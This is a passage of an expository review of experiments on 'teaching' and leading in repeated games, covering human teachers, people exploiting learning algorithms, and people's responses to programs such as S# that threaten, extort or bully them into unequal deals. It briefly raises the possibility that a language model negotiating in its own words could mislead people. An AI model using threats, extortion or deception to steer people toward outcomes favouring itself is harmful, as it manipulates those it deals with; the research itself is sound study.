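Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, had 64 students at New York University play a game with three actions per player for 20 rounds with one partner, then a second game for 20 rounds with another. Each game had a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and no other outcome was better for both players. Only one of the games let players find the equilibrium by discarding dominated actions one after another. In every round, the students chose an action and stated how likely they thought each of their partner's actions was. They earned more for accurate predictions.

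Hyndman and colleagues define a teacher as someone who chooses an action that is not a best response to their own stated beliefs, in order to change the partner's beliefs and earn more later. One pair in the second game played like this:

| Rounds | Teacher's action | Teacher's best response to own beliefs | Learner's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | Equilibrium | Other | Other |
| 6 | Other | Other | Equilibrium |
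| 7 and 8 | Equilibrium | Other | Other |
| 9 to 20 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The teacher expected to lose money in seven of the first eight rounds. The teacher gave up in round 6, but the learner happened to try the equilibrium action in that round, and the teacher started again.

Another teacher was less successful. She played her equilibrium action for ten rounds, although it was a best response to her beliefs in only two of them. Her partner tried his own equilibrium action three times, but his stated beliefs never changed enough to make it his best response. She then mostly stopped playing hers. He would have earned 37% more if he had kept to the equilibrium from round 4.

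About half the pairs reached the equilibrium and stayed there until the end (17 of 32 in the first game and 16 of 32 in the second). The player who settled on the equilibrium first usually did so three or four rounds before their own beliefs justified it, while the second player's actions and beliefs changed at about the same time. Part of this difference may come from how Hyndman and colleagues sorted the players, since players who settle early are more likely to be those whose actions change before their beliefs do.

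Another of their measures does not have that problem. When players departed from their best response in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in one game and 46% in the other, both above the one-third expected from random choice. The percentages fell in the second half, when fewer rounds remained for players to benefit from teaching.

### Why teaching fails

Many of the pairs that failed also had a teacher. In those pairs, 20 players made 22 attempts to lead their partner to the equilibrium, where an attempt is any run of at least three equilibrium actions. In 16 of the attempts, the action was not a best response when the run began. Failed attempts lasted 5.6 rounds on average, whereas in successful pairs where one player settled first, the other followed after 3.2 rounds.

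Hyndman and colleagues attribute the failures to partners who changed their beliefs too slowly. They estimated each player's speed with a version of fictitious play in which the weight of an observation is multiplied by a factor γ every round. If γ is 0, the player expects the partner to repeat its last move, and if γ is 1, every past round counts equally. The average γ was about 0.85 for players in failed pairs. For those who followed a teacher successfully, it was 0.56 in one game and 0.62 in the other.

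Suppose a partner plays one action for three rounds and another for the next three. A player with γ = 0.56 then expects the new action with probability 0.85, compared with only 0.62 for a player with γ = 0.85. Players in failed pairs chose best responses to their own beliefs at least as often as players in successful pairs did before they settled, so the problem was their expectations. The comparison is imperfect because the players in failed pairs include the disappointed teachers as well as their partners.

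Asking people for predictions might make them think more strategically, so Hyndman and colleagues had another 40 students play without being asked for any. In the first game, 65% of pairs reached the equilibrium, slightly more than before, but in the second only 25% did, compared with 50% before. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.4 and p = 0.074), though the second is large enough that an effect can't be ruled out.

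### Making teaching harder

If teaching helps pairs reach an equilibrium, they should reach it less often when teaching is harder. Hyndman and colleagues tested this by giving each player a fourth action, hiding the partner's payoffs, or changing everyone's partner after every round. The table shows how often players chose their equilibrium action.

| | First game, rounds 11–20 | Second game, rounds 11–20 | First game, rounds 51–60 | Second game, rounds 51–60 |
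| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original version | 64.5% | 55.3% | – | – |
| Four actions each | 48.0% | 44.0% | – | – |
| Partner's payoffs hidden | 32.9% | 17.9% | 48.7% | 24.4% |
| New partner every round | 36.0% | 7.0% | 93.0% | 6.0% |

When each player had four actions, 4 of 10 pairs reached the equilibrium in each game. That is less than the original rate of one half, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be due to chance.

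Hiding the partner's payoffs had a much clearer effect. A player who doesn't know them can't work out the equilibrium and so doesn't know what to teach. Followers such as fictitious play and Q-learning never use the partner's payoffs, so if people learned only in those ways, hiding them should have made no difference.

When partners change every round, most of the benefit of teaching a partner goes to other players. Equilibrium play again fell sharply, but in the first game it recovered to 93% when the experimenters added 40 rounds. Players there seem to have reached the equilibrium without teachers. They stopped using the dominated actions one by one, in the order that iterated elimination would remove them. In the second game, where elimination can't lead to the equilibrium, they almost never played it.

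### Teaching at the partner's expense

In the games above, both players had a reason to want the same equilibrium. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, used a game with three equilibria in which the players prefer different ones. The table gives Player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 plays X | Player 2 plays Y | Player 2 plays Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 plays X | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
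| Player 1 plays Y | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
| Player 1 plays Z | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

If both players choose X, they reach a compromise. As in chicken, each would rather play Y while the other gives way by playing Z, but if both play Y, both get their worst payoff. Player 2 has more to gain from insisting on Y, because its payoff in its favourite equilibrium is 8 higher than in the compromise, compared with only 4 higher for Player 1.

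Pairs played for 30 rounds and stated their beliefs in each. Of the 17 pairs in the analysis, six settled on Player 1's favourite outcome, six on Player 2's, and only two on the compromise. The other three did not settle on any outcome. These players were mostly bargaining for their own advantage. By the strict standard of Hyndman and colleagues, only 3 pairs had reached an equilibrium and stayed there by round 20, compared with 9 by round 30.

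Stubbornness seems to have helped Player 2. In the pairs that ended at Player 2's favourite outcome, Player 2 had played Y against its own beliefs in 26% of rounds, compared with 12% in the pairs that ended at Player 1's favourite (p = 0.051). When Player 2 won, it received a payoff of 60 and Player 1 received 30, 10 less than Player 1 would have received from the compromise. Player 1 insisted against its beliefs less often in the pairs where it won (10% of rounds) than in those where it lost (19%), though this difference could be due to chance. A player whose partner gives way quickly doesn't need to go against its beliefs for long, so this measure doesn't capture the easiest wins.

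Terracol and Vaksmann also ran a version in which players met a new partner every round. In the last ten rounds, Player 2's favourite equilibrium made up 10% of the equilibria that players reached, compared with 44% when partners were fixed. Keeping the same partner gave Player 2 the chance to teach, which left Player 1 worse off.

### How cost and reward change teaching

*Learning and Sophistication in Coordination Games* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) varied the incentives directly. In its four games, each player chooses X or Y, and both prefer the equilibrium where both play X to the one where both play Y. The row player gets 12 when both play Y and either 40 or 20 when both play X. If the row player chooses X while the column player still chooses Y, the row player gets either 4 or 12 less than by choosing Y. The column player's payoffs are the same in all four games.

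| Row player's payoff in the good equilibrium | Cost of a failed lesson | Rounds in which the row player taught | Pairs reaching the good equilibrium | Pairs reaching the poor one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 4 | 38% | 53% | 18% |
| 40 | 12 | 26% | 38% | 25% |
| 20 | 4 | 23% | 42% | 16% |
| 20 | 12 | 17% | 27% | 40% |

Teaching here means playing X when Y was the best response to the player's own beliefs. Row players taught more than twice as often when they gave up little by teaching and the reward was high as when they gave up a lot and the reward was low. Column players, whose incentives never changed, taught in 18% to 24% of rounds, with no significant differences between games.

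The row players do not seem to have planned very far ahead. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann fitted a model in which players forecast how their own moves will change their partner's beliefs, and discount future payoffs. A player with a discount factor of 0 never teaches. Allowing the factor to be above zero clearly improved the fit for row players in three of the four games. But in the game where they gave up the least by teaching and stood to gain the most, the estimate was only 0.11, so a payoff in the next round counted about a ninth as much as one in the current round. People may teach only while they expect it to work almost immediately.

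### Teaching a partner to take turns

In these games a teacher only has to repeat one action. Taking turns is harder to teach because the partner must recognise a pattern. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied this with 192 students in Hong Kong. The game represents two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one. If they go to the same spot, they split its catch. In a single round, the good spot earns a fisherman more whatever the other does. If they take turns at the good spot, each averages 70 per round.

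Each student played seven matches, always with a new partner, and every match had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Students in the low-conflict version earned less from always competing for the good spot and lost less by giving it up.

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go to the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
| They go to different spots | 98 and 42 | 120 and 20 |
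| Both go to the bad spot | 21 each | 10 each |
| Cost of choosing the bad spot when the partner chooses the good one | 7 | 40 |
| Matches with turn-taking | 40% | 19% |
| Teaching attempts that succeeded | 48% | 32% |
| Success rate at which teaching breaks even | 4% | 51% |

(The turn-taking rates cover matches of more than four rounds.)

A player who chooses the bad spot loses money in that round whatever they believe, so Cason and colleagues didn't need to ask for predictions. They counted the first player to alternate between the spots as the teacher. If both started alternating at once, the teacher was the one who had begun at the bad spot.

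Most successful lessons were short. One player went to the bad spot in the first round, and the other responded by going there in the second. But one teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner stayed at the good spot. The partner started taking turns only after the teacher seemed to have given up.

Students passed the idea of taking turns on from match to match. When neither player had taken turns before, 20% of pairs did so in the low-conflict game and 7% in the high-conflict game. When both had, every pair did so in both games. Of the 42 successful pairs in which only one player had experience, that player was the teacher in 29.

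The break-even rate is the success rate at which teaching earns as much as both players always choosing the good spot. In the low-conflict game, teachers averaged 65.3 when they succeeded and 48.3 when they failed, so even rare success would justify trying. In the high-conflict game, they averaged 65.5 and 54.2. With a 32% success rate, they earned about 57.8 per round, less than the 60 they would have earned by never teaching. People taught less when teaching meant giving up more, but still more than was profitable.

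The partner's payoffs help explain the difference. In the low-conflict game, partners averaged 68 if they learned to take turns and 60.5 if they didn't. In the high-conflict game, they averaged 69.1 either way, because a partner who didn't learn could profit when the teacher chose the bad spot. Cason and colleagues found little sign that partners pretended not to understand to gain this profit. In 110 of the 120 failed matches where only one player had experience of taking turns, that player chose the bad spot at least once.

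### Kindness, mistakes or slow learning

A player who gives up money in one round might be generous, confused or slow to adapt, rather than trying to teach. These explanations predict different behaviour from teaching, and the experiments allow some tests of which is right.

Players should make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more. Yet in Terracol and Vaksmann's game, between 44% and 50% of departures from the best response consisted of playing Y when Z was best, the departure that lowers a player's payoff the most. This counts against simple error, but it isn't enough to show teaching, because players also did it with changing partners. A better test is whether they do it more often with a fixed partner. Player 2 chose Y against their beliefs in 6.6 of 30 rounds with a fixed partner and 4.0 with changing partners (p = 0.032). For Player 1, the figures were 4.7 and 5.0, so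 there is no sign that a fixed partner led Player 1 to teach more.

A taste for equality could explain Player 1's behaviour, since its favourite equilibrium pays the two players 44 and 46, but not Player 2's, because Player 2 was pushing for the most unequal equilibrium, which pays 30 and 60.

The four coordination games are a better test of kindness and error as explanations. Raising the row player's reward from 20 to 40 doesn't change what its partner would gain or, for given beliefs, what the row player gives up by choosing X in the current round. Generous or careless players should therefore choose X against their beliefs about equally often at both rewards. The row players in these games did so significantly more often at the higher reward, whether they stood to lose a little or a lot if the attempt to teach failed.

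Hyndman and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fehr, Kübler and Danz in which both players could do better than the equilibrium if they cooperated. Six of 27 pairs learned to cooperate. In all six, the player who could gain by defecting in the last round defected. That player had given up money in earlier rounds to maintain cooperation, but the final defection suggests that the motive was at least partly self-interest.

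Slow learners might repeat an action only because they haven't noticed that it no longer pays. In the failed pairs from Hyndman and colleagues' main experiment, players repeated a non-equilibrium action at least four times in a row on 50 occasions. In 36 of these, the action was a best response when the run began, which looks like ordinary habit. Players repeated the equilibrium action that often on 12 occasions, and it was a best response at the start of only three. In the other nine, players gave up some of their payoff from the beginning.

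Finally, a teacher must realise that the partner is learning. Terracol and Vaksmann tested this by comparing players' predictions with what the partner's past moves alone would imply. After playing an action against a fixed partner, players rated the partner 6 to 11 percentage points more likely to respond to it. With changing partners, the effect was less than one point.

Together, these tests are good evidence that some people teach deliberately. They don't show that every costly action is meant to teach, and Player 1's behavior in Terracol and Vaksmann's game is a reason not to assume it.

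### People against learning algorithms

Fairness matters less when the partner is a computer, and experimenters can choose exactly how a computer learns. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2005), in *Rage Against the Machines*, used a market with two firms, one run by a person and the other by a program. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus their combined output, but never below zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. The main possible outcomes were:

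| | Person's output | Computer's output | Person's profit | Computer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Person leads | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Both hold back | 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| Both overproduce | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

More than 600 people took part, most of them online, and many played more than once. They knew that they faced a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which of these five it was:

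- **Best response** replies to the person's last output.
- **Fictitious play** replies to the person's whole record.
- **Trial and error** keeps moving its output in the same direction while profits rise and turns back when they fall.
- **Reinforcement learning** favours outputs that have earned well.
- **Imitation** copies whichever firm made more profit in the last round.

All five included some randomness, which made them harder to recognise.

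People usually earned more than their computer partner, except when it imitated. But across all five algorithms they averaged about 1,112 per round, less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296. On their first attempt, they averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit against best response, fictitious play and trial and error. Those who played again averaged more than the equilibrium profit against best response and fictitious play.

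Players most often exploited best response by acting like Bully. The most successful player against best response produced 55 in all 40 rounds, and the computer learned to produce about half as much. Without the computer's random variation, this would earn the player about 1,458 per round.

Another player found a better plan, a cycle of four outputs. Again ignoring random variation, it works like this:

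| Person's output | Computer's output | Person's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The player floods the market at a small loss, and the computer responds by producing nothing in the next round. The player then reduces output in steps and collects three large profits while the computer recovers. The player, who left the comment "tricked him", earns an average of 1,520, only 2 less than the best possible cycle of this kind.

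The highest profits came against reinforcement learning, which nine of the ten best players faced, but this was mostly luck. The overall winner averaged 2,117 because the computer happened to get stuck producing about 10 units and the player took advantage of it. Profits against this algorithm varied widely, and on average people earned less against it than against best response, fictitious play or trial and error.

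### Why imitation can't be exploited

People earned less than half as much against a computer that used imitation as they did against one that used best response, fictitious play or trial and error. Their profits against imitation fell as the game went on, and the computer did better than they did.

Leading fails against an imitator because it copies whichever player earned more. Suppose the computer produces 36 units and a person tries to lead by producing 54. The profit per unit is 18, so the person makes 972 and the computer 648. The computer then copies the 54, and both make nothing. Leading works against a best-response algorithm because that algorithm produces less when its partner produces more, whereas an imitator produces more too.

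A person also cannot teach the computer to produce less by setting an example. If the person produces 27 while the computer produces 36, the computer makes more profit, so it does not copy the person's lower output. Whenever the price is above cost, the firm with the higher output earns more, so up to an output of 54 the computer copies increases but not reductions. Its output can fall only through its own random variation. The best a person can do is accept the computer's output and respond to it, which makes the person the follower.

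### Do people treat machines differently?

People produced far more against these computers than against other people. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played a similar market game against each other. Those players cooperated slightly, producing about 9% less than the equilibrium output. People playing against the computers produced 33% more than the equilibrium output.

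Weak incentives explain part of this gap. Online players competed only for a place on a public high-score list. When Dürsch and colleagues paid people in a laboratory according to their profits, the excess was 17%. Laboratory players who received a fixed payment produced about as much as online players, so the difference came from the money rather than the setting.

Even the players paid by results tried hardest to lead when the computer played best response, which is where leading works best. They produced an average of 48.7 units against best response and 38.5 against trial and error. People online also produced less when they could see only the previous round, as expected if a longer record helps players work out how to influence the computer.

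Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people hold back from bullying each other because they care about fairness, expect retaliation or think a person is harder to fool. The comparison can't separate these reasons, and the earlier experiment also had a different length and slightly different payoffs. But all three reasons would make a person reluctant to bully another person and willing to bully a machine.

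## Do people follow a machine that leads?

People are quite willing to bully a machine, but a machine's leader strategy works only if the person finds and plays the best response to it. Whether people do so depends on what the machine offers them. The table shows the average payoffs per round for three leaders from earlier sections when the person either always cooperates, accepting the leader's terms, or always defects, refusing them.

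| Leader | Person accepts | Person refuses | Leader's payoff if the person accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma | 1.91 | 1 | 3.73 |
| Bully in chicken | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

Tit-for-tat offers an equal deal, the extortioner keeps most of the gains from cooperation, and Bully leaves its partner with nothing above the security level. Someone who cared only about money would accept all three deals, because accepting always pays more than refusing. Researchers have tested equal deals and extortion fairly directly, but there is much less evidence on whether people give way to a machine that keeps playing for the better role.

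### Accepting an equal deal

Crandall and Goodrich had people play the maze game in which SPaM taught simple learners to cooperate. Every participant came to cooperate with SPaM. This took 84 rounds on average, as long as it took another copy of SPaM. Some participants tried to teach SPaM and others adapted to it, and both approaches worked. Crandall and Goodrich think people cooperated because SPaM started defecting if they tried to defect, but didn't take advantage of them when it had the chance.

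People had more trouble with programs that only follow. Some taught the one-round learner to cooperate, while others gave up in frustration after two or three hundred rounds. The two-round learner was easier to teach but also easier to exploit. Some participants alternated between cooperating and defecting, which gave them an average of 27 per round and the learner 16. The learner kept cooperating because mutual defection would have given it only 15.

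This is weak evidence that SPaM can lead people. Crandall and Goodrich describe the results as preliminary and the participants as informal test subjects. People generally learned to cooperate with each other in this game too, so they may not have needed much leading.

*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) reports a stricter test, which ensured that people knew exactly how the machine would respond. Each of 100 students played 24 prisoner's dilemmas against a robot that cooperated until the student defected, then defected for the rest of that game. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, and before each choice the screen showed what the robot was about to do. Mutual cooperation earned a student 75 points, mutual defection 30, and defecting against a cooperating robot 120. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ, which ranged from 0.1 to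 0.7.

A student who always cooperates can expect 75/(1 − δ) points, and one who always defects can expect 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is better if δ is above 0.5. At δ = 0.7, for example, a student can expect 250 points from cooperating and 190 from defecting. The best plan was therefore to cooperate throughout the eight games with δ above 0.5 and defect throughout the other 16.

The students responded to these incentives. Only 9.5% of them cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.1, compared with 76% when it was 0.7. Still, just 65% of all choices were optimal, and only two students made the best choice every time. Many stopped cooperating partway through a game, perhaps because they guessed they had reached the last round. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which could only lose them points because the robot always kept defecting after a student's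 first defection.

These mistakes did not lose the students many points. On average they earned 3,835 in total, compared with 4,050 for the best plan and 3,600 for always making the same choice. Each point was worth one cent and only a quarter of the games counted towards a student's pay, so some may not have thought hard about every choice. Still, the experiment shows that a threat can fail even when people have been told exactly what it is and have every reason to believe it, which gives a leader another reason to forgive.

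### Telling people what the machine wants

Most leaders can't quiz their partners first, so people have to infer the strategy from the machine's moves. Crandall and colleagues paired people with S++, the program that chooses between leading and following strategies, in four games of at least 50 rounds each. The pairs reached the fair cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also often failed to cooperate with each other in these games.

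In a later study, 66 volunteers played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. In some games, players could send messages from a fixed list before each round. S#, a version of S++, used these messages to announce its plans and also took its partner's proposals into account. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and people sent more praise. Participants still rated S# and human partners about equally for intelligence and clarity.

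People also had more trouble than S# maintaining cooperation. Many people defected after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, and almost all of them earned less as a result. A sizeable share also broke promises they had made in their messages. S# typically kept cooperating and carried out the plans it had proposed.

To find out which kind of message matters, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, used a maze much like the one above and a game with nine blocks. In the block game, two players take turns picking blocks until each has three. A player who gets all the squares earns 40 points and leaves triangles worth 10 for the other, so players who take turns getting the squares average 25 each. The first 48 participants played in silence with another person or a program, without knowing which. In a second study with 48 new participants,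 people could talk to each other, and a small robot spoke for the program. The table shows how many of the 12 pairs in each group had reached the best cooperative outcome after 50 rounds. (The half counts appear to be pairs that fell between two outcomes.)

| Pair | Maze | Block game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Person and silent program | 5 | 1.5 |
| Person and program that comments on past rounds | 5.5 | 3.5 |
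| Person and program that also states plans and threats | 9.5 | 9 |
| Two people talking | 12 | 7 |

The program's comments on past rounds included praise and complaints. These comments alone did not raise its payoffs significantly, but adding plans and threats did. At the start of a lesson, the program proposed cooperation and warned the participant that it would punish defection. After punishing a participant, it said that it forgave them. The presence of a talking robot can't alone explain the improvement, since the robot was also there when the program made only comments.

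*How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) later compared ways for a program to talk to people. Ninety-six people played four games, including chicken, with either S# or a more lenient program called EEE#. Each program had a friendly, a factual, a rude and a silent version. Even the rude versions influenced people more than the silent ones. In a second experiment with 48 people, the researchers removed the friendly S#'s ability to state plans and understand proposals. It then did no better than a silent program, so politeness was not enough when people didn't know what the machine intended.

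The 2018 study also shows why a leader has to act on its threats. After a person exploited it, S# retaliated in the next round 76% of the time, and EEE# only 27%. People exploited EEE# and earned more with it than with S#, while S# earned more than EEE# when it could speak. People liked the friendly and factual versions of S# about as much as those of EEE#, even though S# retaliated more often.

All of these programs chose from prepared phrases. A language model can negotiate in its own words, which might make its intentions clearer but might also make it easier for the model to mislead people.

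### Accepting an unequal deal

An extortioner also rewards cooperation, but keeps more of the benefit. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the students knew only that they would interact with the same opponent for many rounds. Nobody told them that the opponent was a computer. The payoffs were the usual 3, 1, 5 and 0, with each point worth ten cents.

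Two of the programs were extortioners, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They started by cooperating, always cooperated after the student cooperated, and sometimes did so after the student defected. The table gives each program's average payoff in points and its maximum expected payoff in a long game, reached if the student always cooperated.

| Program | Actual payoff | Payoff if the student always cooperates |
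| --- | --- | --- |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1.92 | 3.73 |
| Extortion, factor 1.5 | 2.08 | 3.31 |
| Mild generosity | 2.35 | 3 |
| Strong generosity | 2.37 | 3 |

The extortioners earned more than their opponents, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated with the extortioners in 34% of rounds and with the generous programs in 68%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

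Money can't explain this difference, because students had slightly more to gain by cooperating with the stronger extortioner. In a long game, switching from always defecting to always cooperating would gain a student 0.91 per round against that extortioner and 0.77 against the strongly generous program. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusal to cooperate as a costly punishment. Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating ten percentage points less often lowered a student's payoff by 0.11 and the extortioner's by 0.29.

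*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), reached a different conclusion with the same two strong programs. The experiment had 256 students in eight groups of 32. The groups differed in whether they faced extortion or generosity, whether they played 60 or 500 rounds, and whether they knew the opponent was a computer.

Extortion earned more than generosity only when the students both knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds to learn. There, the extortioner averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, 68% and 65%, but the generous program earned less because it is designed to take most of the loss when its partner defects. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and over the last 60 rounds the extortioner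 averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Students averaged about 1.65 with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program, calculated from the relation between payoffs that each program enforces.

The two experiments don't contradict each other. When Wang and colleagues used 60 rounds and concealed that the opponent was a computer, as Hilbe and colleagues had, the generous program again earned more than the extortionate one. It also earned more over 500 rounds if the students didn't know they were playing a computer, so more time alone didn't give extortion the advantage. Knowing alone didn't either, because students who knew but played only 60 rounds still cooperated less with the extortioner, and the two programs earned about the same.

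Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine and that they need time to learn how a partly random strategy works. Expecting a longer game may also have helped, since behaviour already differed between the short and long games in the first 60 rounds.

People resist human extortioners too. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), the partners of extortionate players often defected at their own expense, and extortion paid off only if the extortioner received a bonus of €10 for winning. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion ended cooperation.

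Power can make extortion more successful. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had more power than others. In one version, powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, while those who did not averaged 22.1. The extortioners' weaker partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

### Giving way to a machine

The clearest test of submission would be to pair people with a program that always drives straight in the game of chicken, and let them see that it won't swerve. The experiments here come close but don't isolate submission, because their programs changed strategy when bullying failed.

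Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, paired 58 people with S++ in chicken and three other games. S++ tends to start chicken with a bullying strategy and moves towards an equal outcome if its partner resists. Across the four games, it earned on average about as much from people as people earned from each other. This average can't show how often people gave way, but S++ evidently gained no large advantage from its aggressive start.

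In the 2015 study by Oudah and colleagues, none of the 12 people who played with the silent S++ program settled into the most unequal arrangement in either game. When the program could state its plans and threats, two of the 12 pairs in the block game ended with one player always getting the squares, as did two of the 12 pairs of people who could talk. These counts don't show whether the person or the program got the larger share. Refusal was also the right response in the maze, where a player got 0 by always giving way and 7 when both players defected.

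The most informative evidence comes from *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020), which used a version of the block game with money. Players could take turns getting the squares or settle for a less profitable division that was fair in every round and needed little trust. Pairs of people who couldn't communicate usually chose this safer division and rarely bullied each other.

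Forty-five other people each played 15 rounds with a robot arm controlled by S#. When the robot gave no signals, people and robot cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. They often blocked each other from completing a set, so both lost money. Two participants proposed taking turns but then refused to give the robot its turn. Another tried to take turns, but the robot kept trying to get the squares for itself.

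When the robot stated its plans, both sides earned more. The robot's average rose from $0.76 to $1.04 per round and the person's from $0.46 to $0.76. The robot still made unequal demands. In 12 of these 22 games it proposed that it should always get the squares, while people proposed this for themselves in only four. Over all 45 games, the robot earned $0.90 per round and people $0.61. People therefore accepted a smaller share at least some of the time, but the robot had to compromise often enough that they weren't simply submitting.

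To test whether people were reacting to the robot itself, Whiting and colleagues also had ten participants play silently with a person who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results looked much like those with the silent robot, and there was significantly more fighting than between two ordinary players. Participants earned about half as much as people who played with an ordinary human partner, while the partner following S# earned about as much as an ordinary partner did. S#'s insistence on the squares therefore reduced people's earnings but barely changed its own. Ten participants are too few to show how many people would give way to a machine that never compromised.

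### Why people refuse

People resist extortion partly because they care about fairness. More than half of the participants in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. With a generous program, a person could get both the highest payoff and an equal outcome by cooperating, but with an extortioner they had to choose between the two.

Many people may also have refused because they habitually reciprocate. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, students cooperated in 81% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22% after it had defected. An extortioner sometimes defects even against steady cooperation, so a person who answers each defection with another will trigger more defections and may never learn what steady cooperation would earn.

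de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, offer some support for this explanation. They had 321 people play 20 rounds against the same kinds of extortionate and generous programs, represented by animated faces. The participants believed they were playing with other people. They cooperated much less with the extortioner, and a statistical analysis attributed about two-thirds of the difference to their lower expectations that it would cooperate. Most of the rest was linked to feeling less joy. Such an analysis can't prove what caused the difference. Friendly expressions helped the generous program but made no difference for the extortioner, whose emotions people found less genuine.

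It is harder to tell whether people refuse out of spite, since refusing an extortioner both harms it and makes the outcome more equal. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested the related idea that people want to outdo machines. In their version of the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperator earns less than they would by cooperating, but more than their partner. People cooperated about as often with an AI as with a person in this game, so they don't generally give up money just to beat a machine. But this AI had not treated them unfairly, so the test doesn't rule out spite towards an extortioner.

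Karpus and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people return an AI's cooperation. Participants played each game only once and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Game | With a person | With an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

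The difference was largest in the trust game, where the second player knew that the partner had already cooperated and chose between 100 points for defecting and 70 for cooperating. It was smaller but statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and not significant in the stag hunt, where a player who expects cooperation has no selfish reason to defect.

People expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person, so distrust doesn't explain these results. In another game, people felt significantly less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than about exploiting a kind person. When Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game. In the game of chicken, they cooperated more than before, perhaps partly because the pandemic had made them more cautious and cooperative.

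In chicken, the people who exploited the AI were mostly counting on it to give way. They might behave differently with a machine that had shown it would keep going, since they would then do better by giving way. These one-shot games can't test that, because the machine has no chance to build a reputation or punish anyone.

Knowing that a partner is a machine may help some leaders and hurt others. It makes people less willing to return a favour, which is a problem for a leader that relies on goodwill. Karpus and colleagues cite a later experiment in which cooperation with a learning program collapsed once people knew it was a program. But the same knowledge seems to have helped Wang and colleagues' extortioner. People may have resented its behaviour less, or they may have realised that refusing to cooperate would not get them better terms from a program.

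## What happens when two leaders meet, and how leaders fare in tournaments

If leading is advantageous, other players will want to lead too, and a leader will then often meet another leader instead of a follower. In chicken, this can leave both players worse off than if they had followed.

### Choosing a role in chicken

Suppose that before a long game of chicken, each player must choose between playing Bully and using a simple learning rule. The table gives the payoffs per round once any learner has adapted. When both players are learners, it gives each 2.5, because either may get the better role.

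| Player's payoff | Partner leads | Partner follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player leads | 1 | 3.5 |
| Player follows | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A player does best by following a leader and leading a follower. Choosing a role is therefore a game of chicken, in which following corresponds to swerving.

If players meet at random and a share p of them lead, the average payoffs are:

leader: 1 · p + 3.5 · (1 − p) = 3.5 − 2.5p

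follower: 1.5 · p + 2.5 · (1 − p) = 2.5 − p

Leaders earn more than followers only while p, the share of leaders, is below two-thirds. If players gradually switch to whichever role earns more, the population settles at two-thirds leaders, with everyone averaging 1.83. They would average 2.5 if they all followed, but then each of them could gain by starting to lead.

The threshold depends on how well followers do with each other. With the scores Littman and Stone measured for Q0, it is 66%. Pairs of Q1 learners did better in chicken, which lowers the threshold to 52%.

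In the assurance game, two Bullies both cooperate and earn 3 each, so a player loses nothing by leading when its partner also leads. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Bullies earn only slightly less than two followers usually do.

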